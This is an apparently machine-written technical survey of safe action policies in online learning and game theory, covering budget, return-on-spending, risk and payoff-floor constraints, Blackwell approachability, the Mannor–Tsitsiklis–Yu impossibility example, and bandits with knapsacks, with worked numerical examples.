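# Safe action policies under constraints and unknown adversaries

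## What a constraint, an adversary and a guarantee are

A safe action policy is a rule for acting that keeps an agent within a stated limit even when the agent cannot predict its surroundings. The limit may concern money, risk or the return the agent earns, and the surroundings may include other agents who gain when this one loses. Most of the theory comes from game theory, online learning and reinforcement learning. Online learning studies decisions made round after round without knowledge of what comes next. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error how to act in changing states. These fields often use different words for the same ideas, so this section defines its terms with one example.

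A firm gives a purchasing agent 100 units of money to spend over 100 rounds. In each round a seller offers one item at a price between 0 and 2 units, and the agent buys or declines. The firm resells what the agent buys, and the agent's reward is the resale value, in the same units. The agent knows nothing about the sellers. The number of rounds is the horizon, T. The money is the budget, B, and B divided by T (here 1 unit) is the per-round budget, b. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action from what it has observed so far. The rule may involve chance, such as buying whenever a coin lands heads.

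### Four kinds of limit

Write cₜ for what the agent pays in round t and vₜ for the value it receives, both of them zero when it declines. A budget is a limit on the total paid over all rounds:

Σ cₜ ≤ B

A limit on the return on spending ties value to cost. For a target multiple ω it reads:

Σ vₜ ≥ ω · Σ cₜ

With ω = 1.5, an agent that has spent 60 units must have bought at least 90 units of value. Castiglioni, Celli and Kroer (2024), in *Online Learning under Budget and ROI Constraints via Weak Adaptivity*, study this minimum return together with a budget, for bidders in online advertising auctions. Purchases can only reduce the remaining budget, but a good purchase can bring the return back up to the minimum after earlier ones have pushed it below.

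A risk limit concerns the distribution of losses. Suppose that some sellers take payment and never deliver, and let Z be the money the agent loses this way over the 100 rounds. One version of the limit caps how often a large loss occurs, and the other caps how large the losses in the tail are on average:

P(Z ≥ z) ≤ δ

CVaR(Z) ≤ z, where CVaR(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) }

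*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) covers two kinds of constraint. A chance constraint limits the probability that the loss reaches a given threshold. The other kind limits the conditional value at risk, which at level α = 0.95 is the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases. Suppose the agent loses nothing with probability 95 per cent, 10 units with probability 4 per cent and 60 units with probability 1 per cent. The probability of losing 10 units or more is then 5 per cent, and the average loss in those cases is (4 × 10 + 1 × 60) / 5 = 20 units. If the largest loss grows from 60 units to 100, the probability stays at 5 per cent but the average rises to 28. A chance constraint suits cases with a clear line between success and failure, such as whether a robot hits an obstacle, but it doesn't limit how bad a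 failure can be.

The remaining kind is a payoff floor, which belongs to games. If the agent plays strategy x and its opponent plays y, the floor requires

E[u(x, y)] ≥ v for every y

where u is the agent's payoff and v the stated value. The words "for every y" carry the weight here, since the agent must reach the floor whatever the opponent does.

### Hard limits, long-term limits and violations

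A hard constraint is a limit that the agent must never break. A long-term constraint applies to a total or an average over all rounds, so a single round may exceed it. In Castiglioni and colleagues' work, the budget is hard and must be met "no matter what", while the return target is soft, meaning the agent may miss it by a total that becomes negligible relative to the number of rounds. The purchasing agent may pay 2 units in one round even though b is 1, but its total payments must never reach 101.

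When a limit tolerates some excess, there are two ways to add up the excess. For example, suppose an agent with a return target of ω = 1 makes three purchases. The first costs 2 and brings value 1, a shortfall of 1. The second costs 1 and brings 3, a surplus of 2. The third costs 2 and brings 1.5, a shortfall of 0.5. If good rounds may cancel bad ones, the cumulative violation is 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the agent has met the target. If only the bad rounds count, it is 1.5. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) gives guarantees for both measures and calls the second one hard constraint violation. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) explains that without the stricter measure, an agent could make up for large early violations by playing very cautiously later. Offsetting violations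 in this way is often acceptable for money but not for injuries.

The stricter measure, which does not let rounds under the limit cancel rounds over it, can count violations against a randomised policy that meets the limit on average. If a policy tosses a coin each round between an action 1 unit over the limit and an action 1 unit under it, its average is exactly on the limit, but the actions it takes add up to about 50 units of violation in 100 rounds. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) therefore computes violation from the randomised strategy rather than from the action drawn, since otherwise even the optimal strategy would accumulate violation in proportion to T. It therefore matters which of the two quantities a theorem bounds.

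### How strong a guarantee is

The same limit can come with guarantees of very different strength. The strongest kind holds surely, in every possible run. A weaker one holds with high probability, say 99 per cent, and a guarantee in expectation concerns only the average over many runs. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven common formulations. For a total cost C and a threshold ξ, the main contrast is between

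E[C] ≤ ξ and P(C ≤ ξ) = 1

and some of their formulations impose the limit separately at every step instead of on the total.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a small experiment to show how much a limit that holds with probability one can differ from a limit in expectation. An agent repeatedly chooses "left", which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, until it chooses "right" and stops. Under a limit of 5 units of damage with probability one, the best policy goes left exactly five times. Under a limit of c units in expectation, the best policy goes left each time with probability c/(1 + c). For c = 5 the probability is 5/6, so the policy meets the limit on average, but a run exceeds 5 units of damage about a third of the time and 10 units about 13 per cent of the time.

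An expectation can still be used to bound a probability. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the chance of entering an unsafe state at least once is no greater than the expected number of entries. An agent that keeps the expected number below 0.01 therefore keeps the chance of any entry below 1 per cent, although it may be more cautious than necessary.

Some guarantees are useful only when T is large. A quantity is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so its average per round goes to zero as T grows. For randomly drawn constraints, Yu and colleagues bound the cumulative violation by a constant times √T · log T. Ignoring the constant, the bound is about 0.014 per round over a million rounds, but over 100 rounds it is about 46 in total, or nearly half a unit per round. It therefore guarantees little for the purchasing agent, which has only 100 rounds.

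The word "hard" needs care for the same reason. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, require that the expected cost stay below its threshold in every episode (one complete run of the task), and they guarantee this with high probability. This requirement is stricter than a long-term constraint, but the actual cost of a single episode may still exceed the threshold, and there is a small probability that the guarantee fails. A budget is hard in a stronger sense when the agent tracks its spending and never goes over the limit.

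### Who sets the prices, and what the agent sees

What the agent can guarantee also depends on where prices and values come from. In a random environment, they come from a fixed probability distribution, and each round is independent of the others. The agent does not know the distribution but can estimate it. An oblivious adversary fixes all its moves in advance. For example, the sellers might write down all 100 offers before the first round. These moves can be arbitrarily bad for the agent, but the agent's actions cannot change them. An adaptive adversary chooses each move after seeing the agent's earlier moves, like a seller who raises the price after two quick acceptances.

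An adaptive adversary need not be hostile; it only has to respond to the agent's actions. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of a discount that leads customers to grow fond of a product and later pay full price for it. Such responses also make any comparison with what another policy would have earned less clear, because the environment would have responded differently to that policy.

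Even a powerful adversary usually doesn't know the result of the agent's coin toss in the current round, which is why random policies matter so much. Suppose the agent must choose one of two sellers in each of 100 rounds, and loses 1 unit for a bad choice and nothing for a good one. If the policy is deterministic, an oblivious adversary who knows it can work out all 100 choices beforehand and make the chosen seller the bad one each time. The agent loses 100 units, although one of the two sellers was bad in at most 50 rounds. Slivkins states more generally that with K actions and T rounds, any deterministic algorithm can lose T while the best single action loses at most T/K. The randomised algorithm Hedge avoids this. It gives each action a weight, shrinks the weights of actions that have done badly, and draws its next action with probability proportional to the weights. Its expected loss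 exceeds that of the best single action by an amount of order √(T log K), which is sublinear in T.

Hedge needs full feedback, which means the agent learns after each round what every action would have yielded. For example, an investor who buys one stock can look up the prices of all the others. Under bandit feedback, the agent learns only the result of the action it chose, so it must sometimes spend money just to find out what an offer would yield. In a more informative setting, the agent sees the current offer before it decides. *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent still does not know whether the money would buy something better later.

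### Regret, competitive ratio and feasibility margin

Regret is a benchmark's reward minus the agent's, and the competitive ratio is the benchmark's reward divided by the agent's, so an agent that matches the benchmark has a ratio of 1. The usual benchmark is the best fixed policy in hindsight, which is the single rule, possibly randomized, that someone who had seen all the offers would have chosen to follow throughout.

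*Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2018) contains an example that fits the purchasing agent after a change of units. Every item costs 2, so the agent can afford 50 items in 100 rounds. In the first 50 rounds each item is worth 3. In the last 50 rounds each item is worth either 6 or nothing, and the agent cannot tell which.

If the late items are worthless, the best fixed policy buys in every round until the money runs out halfway through, and earns 150. If they are worth 6, the best fixed policy tosses a coin each round to decide whether to buy, and gets about 25 early items and 25 late ones, for a reward of about 225. The agent must decide how many items to buy early before it knows which case it is in.

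| Items bought early | Reward, regret and ratio if late items are worthless | Reward, regret and ratio if late items are worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150, 0, 1 | 150, 75, 1.5 |
| 40 | 120, 30, 1.25 | 180, 45, 1.25 |
| 25 | 75, 75, 2 | 225, 0, 1 |
| 0 | 0, 150, unbounded | 300, −75, 0.75 |

Buying 40 items early is the best compromise by the ratio, and no policy can guarantee a ratio below 1.25. The best compromise by regret is to buy 37.5 items early on average, which gives a regret of 37.5 in either case. Doubling both horizon and budget doubles that regret, so it grows in proportion to T, and a longer horizon does not lower the regret per round. This is why Immorlica and colleagues use the competitive ratio when an adversary controls prices and values. The benchmark is modest. In the bottom row of the table, an agent that saves everything and is lucky beats it, because a fixed policy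 cannot switch at half-time.

The feasibility margin, m, measures how much room the constraints leave. The literature calls it Slater's parameter. Each available policy has a smallest slack over the constraints, and m is the largest of these values across policies. Suppose the agent has its budget of 1 unit per round and a return target of ω = 1. Never buying leaves a slack of 1 on the budget and 0 on the return. Buying everything costs 1.2 per round and brings a value of 1.4, exceeding the budget by 0.2. Buying only from the best seller costs 0.5 and brings 0.7, leaving slacks of 0.5 and 0.2. If the only available policies are these three and random mixtures of them, m is 0.2.

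The margin matters because it determines how fast an agent can make up for a mistake. With a margin of 0.2 per round on the return target, a shortfall of 1 unit takes 5 rounds to recover, and with a margin of 0.01 it takes 100. Many bounds therefore have the margin in the denominator and become useless as it approaches zero, though Yu and colleagues obtain theirs without assuming a positive margin. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) cites an older impossibility result that, even with a margin, regret and violation cannot always both be sublinear against adversarial constraints if the benchmark has to meet the limit only in the long run.

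### The maximin value

Matching pennies, a very small game, shows how high a payoff floor can be. The agent and an opponent each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. The agent wins 1 unit if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ.

If the agent plays heads with probability p, its expected payoff is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 against an opponent who plays heads, and 1 − 2p against one who plays tails. Each payoff is the negative of the other, so the worse of the two is never above zero, and it equals zero only at p = 1/2. An agent that always plays heads can lose 1 unit every game, and one that plays heads 60 per cent of the time can lose 0.2 units per game on average. An agent that tosses a fair coin cannot do worse than 0 on average, even if the opponent knows its strategy.

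That figure of 0 is the maximin value, the highest expected payoff that an agent can secure against every possible opponent. Shah writes it in lecture slides on game theory as

V = max over x of min over y of xᵀAy

where A is the table of payoffs and x and y are the probabilities with which the two sides choose their actions. The agent picks the x whose worst case is best. The result can look strange. If the agent wins 7 units instead of 1 when both play heads, and nothing else changes, the two expected payoffs become 8p − 1 and 1 − 2p. They are equal at p = 0.2, where both are 0.6. So the agent secures the most by playing its lucrative action only one time in five, since an opponent who expected heads would simply play tails.

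By the minimax theorem, the opponent in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, can limit the agent to exactly its maximin value. Slivkins also shows that an agent with sublinear regret earns, on average per round, at least the maximin value minus its regret divided by the number of rounds, T. Its guaranteed average therefore approaches the maximin value as T grows, even if the agent hasn't solved the game beforehand.

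The floor is guaranteed only in expectation. An agent that plays 100 games of ordinary matching pennies by tossing a fair coin ends up 20 or more units down in about 3 per cent of runs.

### When doing nothing is safe

The budget is easier to keep than the other limits, because the purchasing agent can stay within it against any seller by declining to buy, even without knowing the prices. Models of spending include declining as an action with no cost and no reward, under names such as the null arm or the void action. The algorithm that Castiglioni and colleagues describe switches to this action permanently once the remaining money might not cover the next purchase. With prices of up to 2 units, it switches when the agent has less than 2 units left.

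The agent can always keep to its budget, so the open question is how much reward it gives up by doing so. An agent that never buys stays within its budget but earns nothing. If the agent spends now, it may run short later, but it may also never use what it saves. Braverman and colleagues call this the "spend-or-save" dilemma. In the worst case, every algorithm that respects the budget has regret proportional to T when compared with a fixed random policy followed until the money runs out.

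Declining to buy protects a return target less reliably than it protects a budget. An agent that never buys meets the target, with zero value against zero cost. But if the agent has paid 50 units for goods worth 45, declining from then on leaves a shortfall of 5, which only profitable purchases can remove, if the sellers offer any. The theorems in *Learning to Bid with Unknown Private Values in Budget-Constrained First-Price Auctions* (2026) reflect this difference. For the budget, the algorithm stops bidding when the money is gone and the theorem bounds only regret, whereas for the return target the violation must be bounded too. The feasibility margin also differs. With only a budget, it is the per-round budget b, which the agent knows from the start. With a return target, it depends on what the sellers will offer, which the agent does not know.

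An agent may not be able to satisfy a risk limit or a payoff floor by doing nothing. If the firm already holds stock whose price can collapse, an agent that does nothing still carries the risk. In matching pennies, the agent has to play, and no policy guarantees it an expected payoff of even 0.1 per game.

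## When a long-run limit can be guaranteed at all

When an agent can't keep within a limit by doing nothing, whether it meets the limit depends partly on what others do. Blackwell's *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956) gives the exact condition under which an agent can keep a long-run average within a limit against every opponent. The theorem covers several averages at once, so it also applies when the agent wants to guarantee a reward while keeping the limit. It is harder to determine how much reward the agent can guarantee, and the most natural benchmark, the best fixed policy in hindsight, is too ambitious.

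### Steering an average into a set

Suppose that each round yields several numbers instead of one, such as a reward and a penalty. They make up the round's outcome, which is a point in the plane or in a space of more dimensions. The agent wants its average outcome to end up in a target set S, for example all points with a reward of at least 0 and a penalty of at most 0. S has to be closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). The two sides move at the same time, and each may use a mixed action, which is a random choice with stated probabilities. S is approachable if the agent has a policy that brings the distance between its average outcome and S to zero, whatever the opponent does. Blackwell proved that S is approachable exactly when

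for every mixed action q of the opponent, the agent has a mixed action p with f(p, q) in S

where f(p, q) is the expected outcome of the round.

The agent needs these replies because, if it has none to some q, the opponent can play q in every round and keep the average outcome a fixed distance away from S. The condition has to cover mixed actions as well as pure ones. In matching pennies, for example, the agent has a winning reply to heads and to tails but none to a fair coin flip, so it cannot guarantee an average payoff above 0.

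It is more surprising that the replies are enough, since the agent has to act before it knows q. In the earlier example of two sellers, A and B, suppose that exactly one is bad in each round and choosing it costs the agent 1 unit. The agent keeps two running averages, its regret towards A (how much more it has lost than if it had always chosen A) and its regret towards B. It wants neither to be positive. If it knew how often each seller would be bad, it could choose the better one, so it has a reply to every q. But no single mixed action keeps both expected regrets at or below zero in one round whichever move the opponent makes.

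The agent can always achieve something weaker in a single round. For any straight line (or plane, in three dimensions) with S entirely on one side, the agent has a mixed action whose expected outcome falls on the line or on S's side of it, whatever the opponent does. Scoring each outcome by how far it lies beyond the line turns the round into an ordinary zero-sum game with a single payoff. For every q, the agent has a reply that keeps the score at or below zero, so by the minimax theorem it has one mixed action that does so against every q.

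Blackwell's strategy draws a new line in every round. Kroer (2020), in *Blackwell Approachability and Regret Matching*, presents it geometrically:

1. The agent computes its average outcome so far. If this lies in S, any action will do.
2. Otherwise, the agent finds the point of S that is nearest to the average.
3. It draws the line through that point at right angles to the segment between the point and the average. All of S lies on the other side of this line from the average.
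4. It plays a mixed action whose expected outcome lies on S's side of the line, whatever the opponent does.

Suppose after 100 rounds the agent has made 70 bad choices, while A was bad 40 times and B 60 times. Its average regret is 0.3 towards A and 0.1 towards B. The nearest point at which neither regret is positive is (0, 0), and the line is 0.3x + 0.1y = 0. If the agent now chooses A with probability 3/4, the expected outcome is (−0.25, 0.75) when A is bad and (0.25, −0.75) when B is bad, and both points lie on the line. The general rule, called regret matching, is to choose each action with probability proportional to its positive regret.

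The average approaches S because each new outcome can move it sideways or inwards but, in expectation, never straight outwards. If L is the greatest length of an outcome vector and dₜ is the distance from S after t rounds, Kroer's calculation gives, up to a change of units,

(t + 1)² · dₜ₊₁² ≤ t² · dₜ² + 4L²

Adding this up over T rounds gives a distance of at most 2L/√T. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026) states this bound for the general case. In the seller example L is 1, so the average regret is at most 0.2 units after 100 rounds and 0.02 after 10,000. These figures are for expected outcomes given the agent's mixed actions. Drawing the actual actions at random adds an error that also shrinks to zero.

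### The constrained value

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, applied the theorem to an agent that tries to earn a high average reward while keeping its average penalty within a limit c₀. Their motivating case is a wireless transmitter that has to get many messages through on limited average power, when the power each message will need is unknown. They require that, with probability one, any excess of the average penalty over c₀ shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

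If the agent's only goal is to meet the limit, it can guarantee this exactly when, for every mixed action of the opponent, the agent has a mixed action whose expected penalty against it is at most c₀. If the opponent has a mixed action against which every reply exceeds the limit, the opponent can repeat that action forever, and the agent cannot meet the limit in the long run.

Now suppose that the agent also demands an average reward of at least w. The target set consists of all points with a reward of at least w and a penalty of at most c₀. It is convex, so the agent can approach it exactly when it has, for every q, a reply that keeps to the limit and earns at least w. The highest w for which this holds is the constrained value:

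v = min over q of max over { p : C(p, q) ≤ c₀ } of R(p, q)

where R and C are the expected reward and penalty. The agent can't secure more than v, because the opponent can play the minimising q in every round. Against a constant q, the agent's long-run average reward and penalty are those of a single mixed action, namely the average of all the mixed actions it has used. If that average action keeps to the limit, it earns at most v.

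In the formula the opponent moves first and the agent replies, whereas the maximin value in the previous section has the agent moving first. The order makes no difference without a constraint, but Mannor and colleagues point out that it can matter with one, because q determines which actions the agent may use. An agent that had to announce one mixed action in advance and keep within the limit against every q might only be able to guarantee less than v. In repeated play, the agent can do better because it can adjust its actions as the average drifts.

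The constrained value is a worst case, and many opponents will do less damage. *Efficient Opportunistic Approachability* (Marinov, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) gives algorithms that steer the average into a smaller target set whenever the opponent uses only some of its possible moves, even though the agent does not know in advance which ones. A more ambitious goal is to match the hindsight reward. Let q now stand for the frequencies of the opponent's actual moves. The hindsight reward, r\*(q), is the highest reward that a fixed mixed action could have earned against those frequencies while keeping to the limit on average. In a game without constraints, an agent with sublinear regret matches this reward in the long run, but Mannor and colleagues showed that an agent under a long-run limit sometimes cannot.

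### A game in which hindsight wins

Their counterexample has two actions on each side. We call the agent's actions bold (first row) and cautious (second row), and the opponent's lenient (first column) and strict (second column). Each cell gives the agent's reward and then its penalty, and the average penalty must not exceed 0.

| | Opponent lenient | Opponent strict |
|---|---|---|
| Agent bold | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |
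| Agent cautious | 0, −1 | −1, −1 |

Bold play always earns a reward of 1. It incurs a penalty against a strict opponent and otherwise earns a credit of 1, which can offset earlier penalties. Cautious play always earns the credit but earns less reward.

Let q be the share of rounds in which the opponent is strict, and let α be the probability with which a fixed policy is bold. The average reward and penalty are

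R = α − (1 − α)q and C = 2αq − 1

Both rise with α, so the best policy is as bold as the limit allows, which means 2αq ≤ 1. If q is at most 1/2, the policy can be bold in every round and earn 1. If q is larger, the highest permitted α is 1/(2q), and substituting it into R gives the rest of the formula:

r\*(q) = 1 for q ≤ 1/2

r\*(q) = 1/2 + 1/(2q) − q for q ≥ 1/2

At q = 3/4 the hindsight reward is about 0.42, and at q = 1 it is 0. The constrained value v is the lowest point of this curve, so v = 0. The agent can guarantee at least this value by tossing a fair coin in every round. This earns (1 − q)/2 on average and keeps the expected penalty at or below zero against either move.

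The opponent can prevent the agent from reaching r\* by repeating a two-part cycle. It plays strict until the agent's overall share of bold rounds is at most 3/4, then plays lenient for as many rounds as the strict run lasted.

If an agent stays bold more than 3/4 of the time, the strict run never ends, and the agent's average penalty tends towards at least 2 × 3/4 − 1 = 1/2, far over the limit. An agent that respects the limit must therefore eventually let its share of bold rounds fall to 3/4 in every strict run. Suppose the share first falls to 3/4 after 400 strict rounds, 300 of them bold. The opponent then plays 400 lenient rounds. Even if the agent is bold in all of them, it has been bold in 700 of 800 rounds, or 7/8. Later lenient runs are never longer than all the rounds before them, so the share at the end of a lenient run is never above 7/8. Only bold rounds earn a positive reward,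 and they earn 1 each, so the average reward at the end of a lenient run is also at most 7/8.

At those same moments, the opponent has been strict in exactly half of all rounds, so the hindsight reward is 1. The agent therefore falls short by at least 1/8 per round infinitely often. Its total regret at those moments is at least T/8, so its regret is not sublinear.

The agent cannot rely on future lenient rounds to offset constraint violations it incurs now. In hindsight, the lenient rounds would have made up for bolder actions during the strict ones. But during a strict run, the agent cannot know whether lenient rounds will follow, and if they never do, the violations are never offset.

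### What the agent can attain instead

Mannor and colleagues replace r\* with its convex hull, the highest convex function that never exceeds r\*. A convex function never rises above the straight line between two points of its graph. In the game, r\*(0) = 1 and r\*(1) = 0, so the hull cannot exceed the line 1 − q. This line never exceeds r\*, because for q ≥ 1/2 the difference r\*(q) − (1 − q) equals 1/(2q) − 1/2, which is never negative. The hull is therefore exactly 1 − q. At q = 1/2 the guaranteed reward is 1/2, while the best reward in hindsight is 1.

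The agent can attain the hull in every game in which it can keep the limit. The proof adds the opponent's move to the outcome of each round, so the average includes the reward, the penalty and q. The points with a reward of at least the hull at q and a penalty within the limit form a convex set, and the best reply to each q gives a point in that set. By Blackwell's theorem, the agent can therefore make the average approach the set. The same proof fails for r\* because the points above a curve that isn't convex do not form a convex set.

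In this game the steering rule is short enough to write out. Define the surplus of a round as the reward minus 1 if the opponent was lenient, and as the reward itself if it was strict. The average surplus is then the average reward minus (1 − q), so the agent has to keep the average surplus at or above zero and the average penalty at or below zero. The surplus and penalty of each combination are:

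| | Opponent lenient | Opponent strict |
|---|---|---|
| Agent bold | 0, −1 | 1, 1 |
| Agent cautious | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |

No single mixed action satisfies both demands. To keep the surplus from going negative against a lenient opponent, the agent must always be bold, but to keep the penalty down against a strict one, it can be bold at most half the time. For any given q, however, the agent can satisfy both demands by being bold with probability 1/(1 + q). Under Blackwell's strategy, the agent plays bold when the average surplus is further below zero than the average penalty is above zero, and cautious when the penalty is further over. If both demands are met, it may play either action. The longest outcome vector has length √2, so the distance from the target is at most 2√2/√T, or about 0.03 after 10,000 rounds.

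With a single constraint, no continuous function that lies above the hull at any point is attainable. Mannor and colleagues proved this by generalizing the following example. The opponent is strict for a long stretch and then lenient for an equally long one. At the end of the strict stretch, the agent's average penalty must be close to zero, since the opponent might stay strict. The agent can therefore have been bold in only about half of those rounds, and its average reward over the whole stretch is about zero. In the lenient stretch it earns 1 per round. Its overall average reward is then 1/2, which equals the hull at q = 1/2, so the figure of 7/8 in the counterexample overstated what the agent can earn. The agent also finishes with an average penalty of about −1/2, but it gains this slack too late to use it.

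Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, have since removed the continuity requirement. For several constraints, Mannor and colleagues proved that the agent can attain the hull but left open whether it can attain more. Their proof for one constraint ranks the opponent's stretches by how much extra reward the agent would gain by accepting a little extra penalty, and with two kinds of penalty there is no single ranking of this sort.

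Blackwell's strategy can be hard to carry out in larger games, because the agent has to find the nearest point of a set that may have no simple description. Mannor and colleagues instead use calibrated forecasts of the opponent's play. If forecasts are calibrated, the opponent is strict in, for example, 70 per cent of the rounds for which the forecast was 70 per cent. The agent treats each forecast as true and plays the best reply that keeps to the limit. Among the rounds with a given forecast, it earns about the hindsight reward for that forecast, so overall it earns an average of values of r\*, which is never below the hull.

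The known methods of calibrated forecasting take exponential time, so for a practical test the researchers used two heuristic algorithms, neither of which has the theorem's guarantee. On a 90-minute record of computer activity with more than 500,000 interrupts, the algorithms decided when to put the processor to sleep, subject to a limit on the average delay penalty. The algorithm that forecast the next interrupt from recent ones saved more power at the same delay penalty than the one that put exponential weights on its actions.

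### What the impossibility covers

The 2009 result mentioned in the previous section shows that regret and cumulative violation cannot always both be sublinear. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) makes explicit that this result concerns one benchmark, the best fixed policy that meets the limit over the whole run.

The agent can still match hindsight in many games. If only the agent's own actions affect the penalty, the set of permitted policies is the same for every q. The hindsight reward is then the maximum of several linear functions of q, which is always convex, so it coincides with its hull. The same is true if only the opponent affects the penalty. Regret was unavoidable in the budget example of Immorlica and colleagues, even though every item cost 2 units and only the agent's choices affected spending, because their benchmark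 could spend all its money in the first half and then stop. A fixed policy that must stay within the per-round budget on average over all 100 rounds can buy only half the time, and an agent that tosses a fair coin in every round to decide whether to buy matches it in expectation.

Requiring the limit to hold only at a known horizon, rather than at every late moment, doesn't help in the bold-and-cautious game, even though the agent could then exceed the limit early and make up for it before the end. Let T be 1,000 and let the opponent be strict for the first 500 rounds. If it is lenient afterwards, the best reward in hindsight is 1,000, and each cautious round in the first half puts the agent 2 units further behind that total. So the agent has to be bold in almost every one of those rounds, and it reaches the halfway point with a reward of 500 and a penalty of 500.

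Suppose, however, that 100 of the last 500 rounds are strict, in random order. Then q is 0.6 and the hindsight benchmark is about 733. To bring the total penalty back to zero, the agent has to be cautious in every remaining round, and it finishes with 400. To earn 733, it would have to be bold in about 56 per cent of the remaining rounds, and it would finish about 111 units over the limit. These totals grow in proportion to T. The opponent can pick one of the two sequences before the first round, so even an oblivious adversary can force this result.

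Researchers escaped the impossibility by asking less of the benchmark. Bechavod, Lu and Roth (2025), in *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints*, describe what has become the standard choice, which admits only actions that satisfy the constraint in every single round:

c(a, yₜ) ≤ 0 for every t

where a is the fixed action and yₜ is what the environment does in round t. Such an action can't use credit from one round to pay for another. In the game, if the opponent plays both moves at least once, a fixed mixed action that meets the limit in expectation against each of them can be bold at most half the time, and it earns (1 − q)/2.

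| Share of strict rounds, q | Hindsight, limit met on average | Convex hull | Hindsight, limit met in every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is never higher than the hull in any game. A policy that meets the limit against each move the opponent makes also meets it against any mixture of those moves. So for any division of the run into stretches, the policy earns no more in each stretch than the best permitted reply to the opponent's moves in that stretch. The hull is the lowest average that these best replies can earn under any such division. An agent that attains the hull therefore has sublinear regret against every such policy. Later algorithms, which belong with guarantees on the return on spending, reach the same benchmark with far less computation.

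*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) uses benchmarks between the two extremes, comparing the agent with policies that keep to the budget over every window of K rounds. A window of one round gives the every-round benchmark, and a window as long as the whole run gives the benchmark that the agent cannot match.

How much an agent loses by accepting the every-round benchmark depends on the problem, and sometimes it loses nothing. Gibbs and colleagues study a program that decides which outputs of an AI system an expert should check. The limit is that at most a share α of the system's errors may go unchecked, and the reward is the share of outputs the expert doesn't have to check. Each output comes with a confidence score. Suppose α is 10 per cent and 60 per cent of the outputs have higher scores than any erroneous one. A policy that always skips those outputs,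 and skips each of the others with probability 10 per cent, spares the expert 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 64 per cent of the outputs. Gibbs and colleagues proved that the convex hull and the every-round benchmark are identical in this problem, so no algorithm can guarantee more than 64 per cent if the outputs may arrive in any order.

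## Spending a fixed budget when future prices and rewards are unknown

An agent with a budget can't make up later for overspending early, so in every round it must decide whether to spend or save. Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins introduced the standard model of this problem, called bandits with knapsacks, in 2013. The name combines the bandit problem, in which an agent learns by trial which of several actions gives the highest reward, with the knapsack problem, in which it packs the most valuable load it can within a weight limit.

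In each round of the combined problem, the agent picks one of K actions, which brings a reward and uses up some of the budget. The reward and the amount used each lie between 0 and 1. The void action is always available. Play ends after T rounds or when the budget runs out. The budget need not be money. In an example from Immorlica and colleagues, it is a seller's limited stock. Suppose a shop has 500 coats, expects 10,000 visitors and quotes each visitor a price. A sale at price p brings a reward of p and uses up one coat. The shop sells out early if its prices are too low and has coats left over if they are too high.

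The action that earns the most per round may not earn the most in total. With a budget of 100 and 1,000 rounds, an action that earns 0.6 at a cost of 1 brings in 60 before the money runs out, while one that earns 0.4 at a cost of 0.5 brings in 80.

### Why no plan does better than 5/4

The earlier example, with 50 affordable items and a best achievable ratio of 1.25, is a version of one that Immorlica and colleagues give for any horizon T. The budget is T/2, and each purchase costs 1. A purchase earns 1/2 in the first half of the rounds. In the second half, either every purchase earns 1 or every purchase earns nothing.

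Let x be the number of purchases the agent makes in the first half, on average over its own coin tosses. The two cases look the same until half-time, so x is the same in both. If the late items are worthless, the best fixed policy earns T/4 by buying until half-time, while the agent earns x/2. If the late items are worth 1, the best fixed policy earns 3T/8 by tossing a coin in every round, while the agent earns at most x/2 + (T/2 − x), which is (T − x)/2. The two competitive ratios are

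T / (2x) if the late items are worthless

3T / (4(T − x)) if the late items are worth 1

The upper ratio falls as x grows and the lower one rises, so the larger of the two is smallest where they meet. That happens at x = 0.4T, which is 80 per cent of the budget, and both ratios are then 5/4. Randomising doesn't help, because only the average number of early purchases enters the formulas. (For short horizons the bound is slightly below 5/4, since a policy that tosses coins may run out of money a little early.)

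The bound holds even for an agent that sees every action's reward and cost before choosing, so better information about the current round would not remove it.

### From two phases to a bound of order log T

With more phases, the agent has to make the same kind of commitment repeatedly. Immorlica and colleagues divide the T rounds into n = T/B phases of B rounds each. An item always costs 1, so the agent could spend its whole budget in any one phase. The item's value is b in the first phase, 2b in the second, 3b in the third and so on, but after any phase it may drop to zero permanently.

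Suppose the value drops to zero after phase k. The best fixed policy buys with probability 1/k until then, which spreads the budget evenly over the k phases and earns the average of their values on every unit spent. The agent does not know k, so it needs a spending schedule that does tolerably well for every k. The best schedule makes the ratio the same for all of them. If the agent spends α₁ in the first phase, it should spend α₁/(2j) in each later phase j. Since the total is B, the ratio comes to

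B/α₁ = 1 + ½ · (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

With two phases this is 5/4 again. With 10 phases it is about 1.96, with 100 about 3.09, and with 1,000 about 4.24. The sum grows like the logarithm of n. For example, if the budget is √T, there are √T phases, and the bound grows in proportion to log T.
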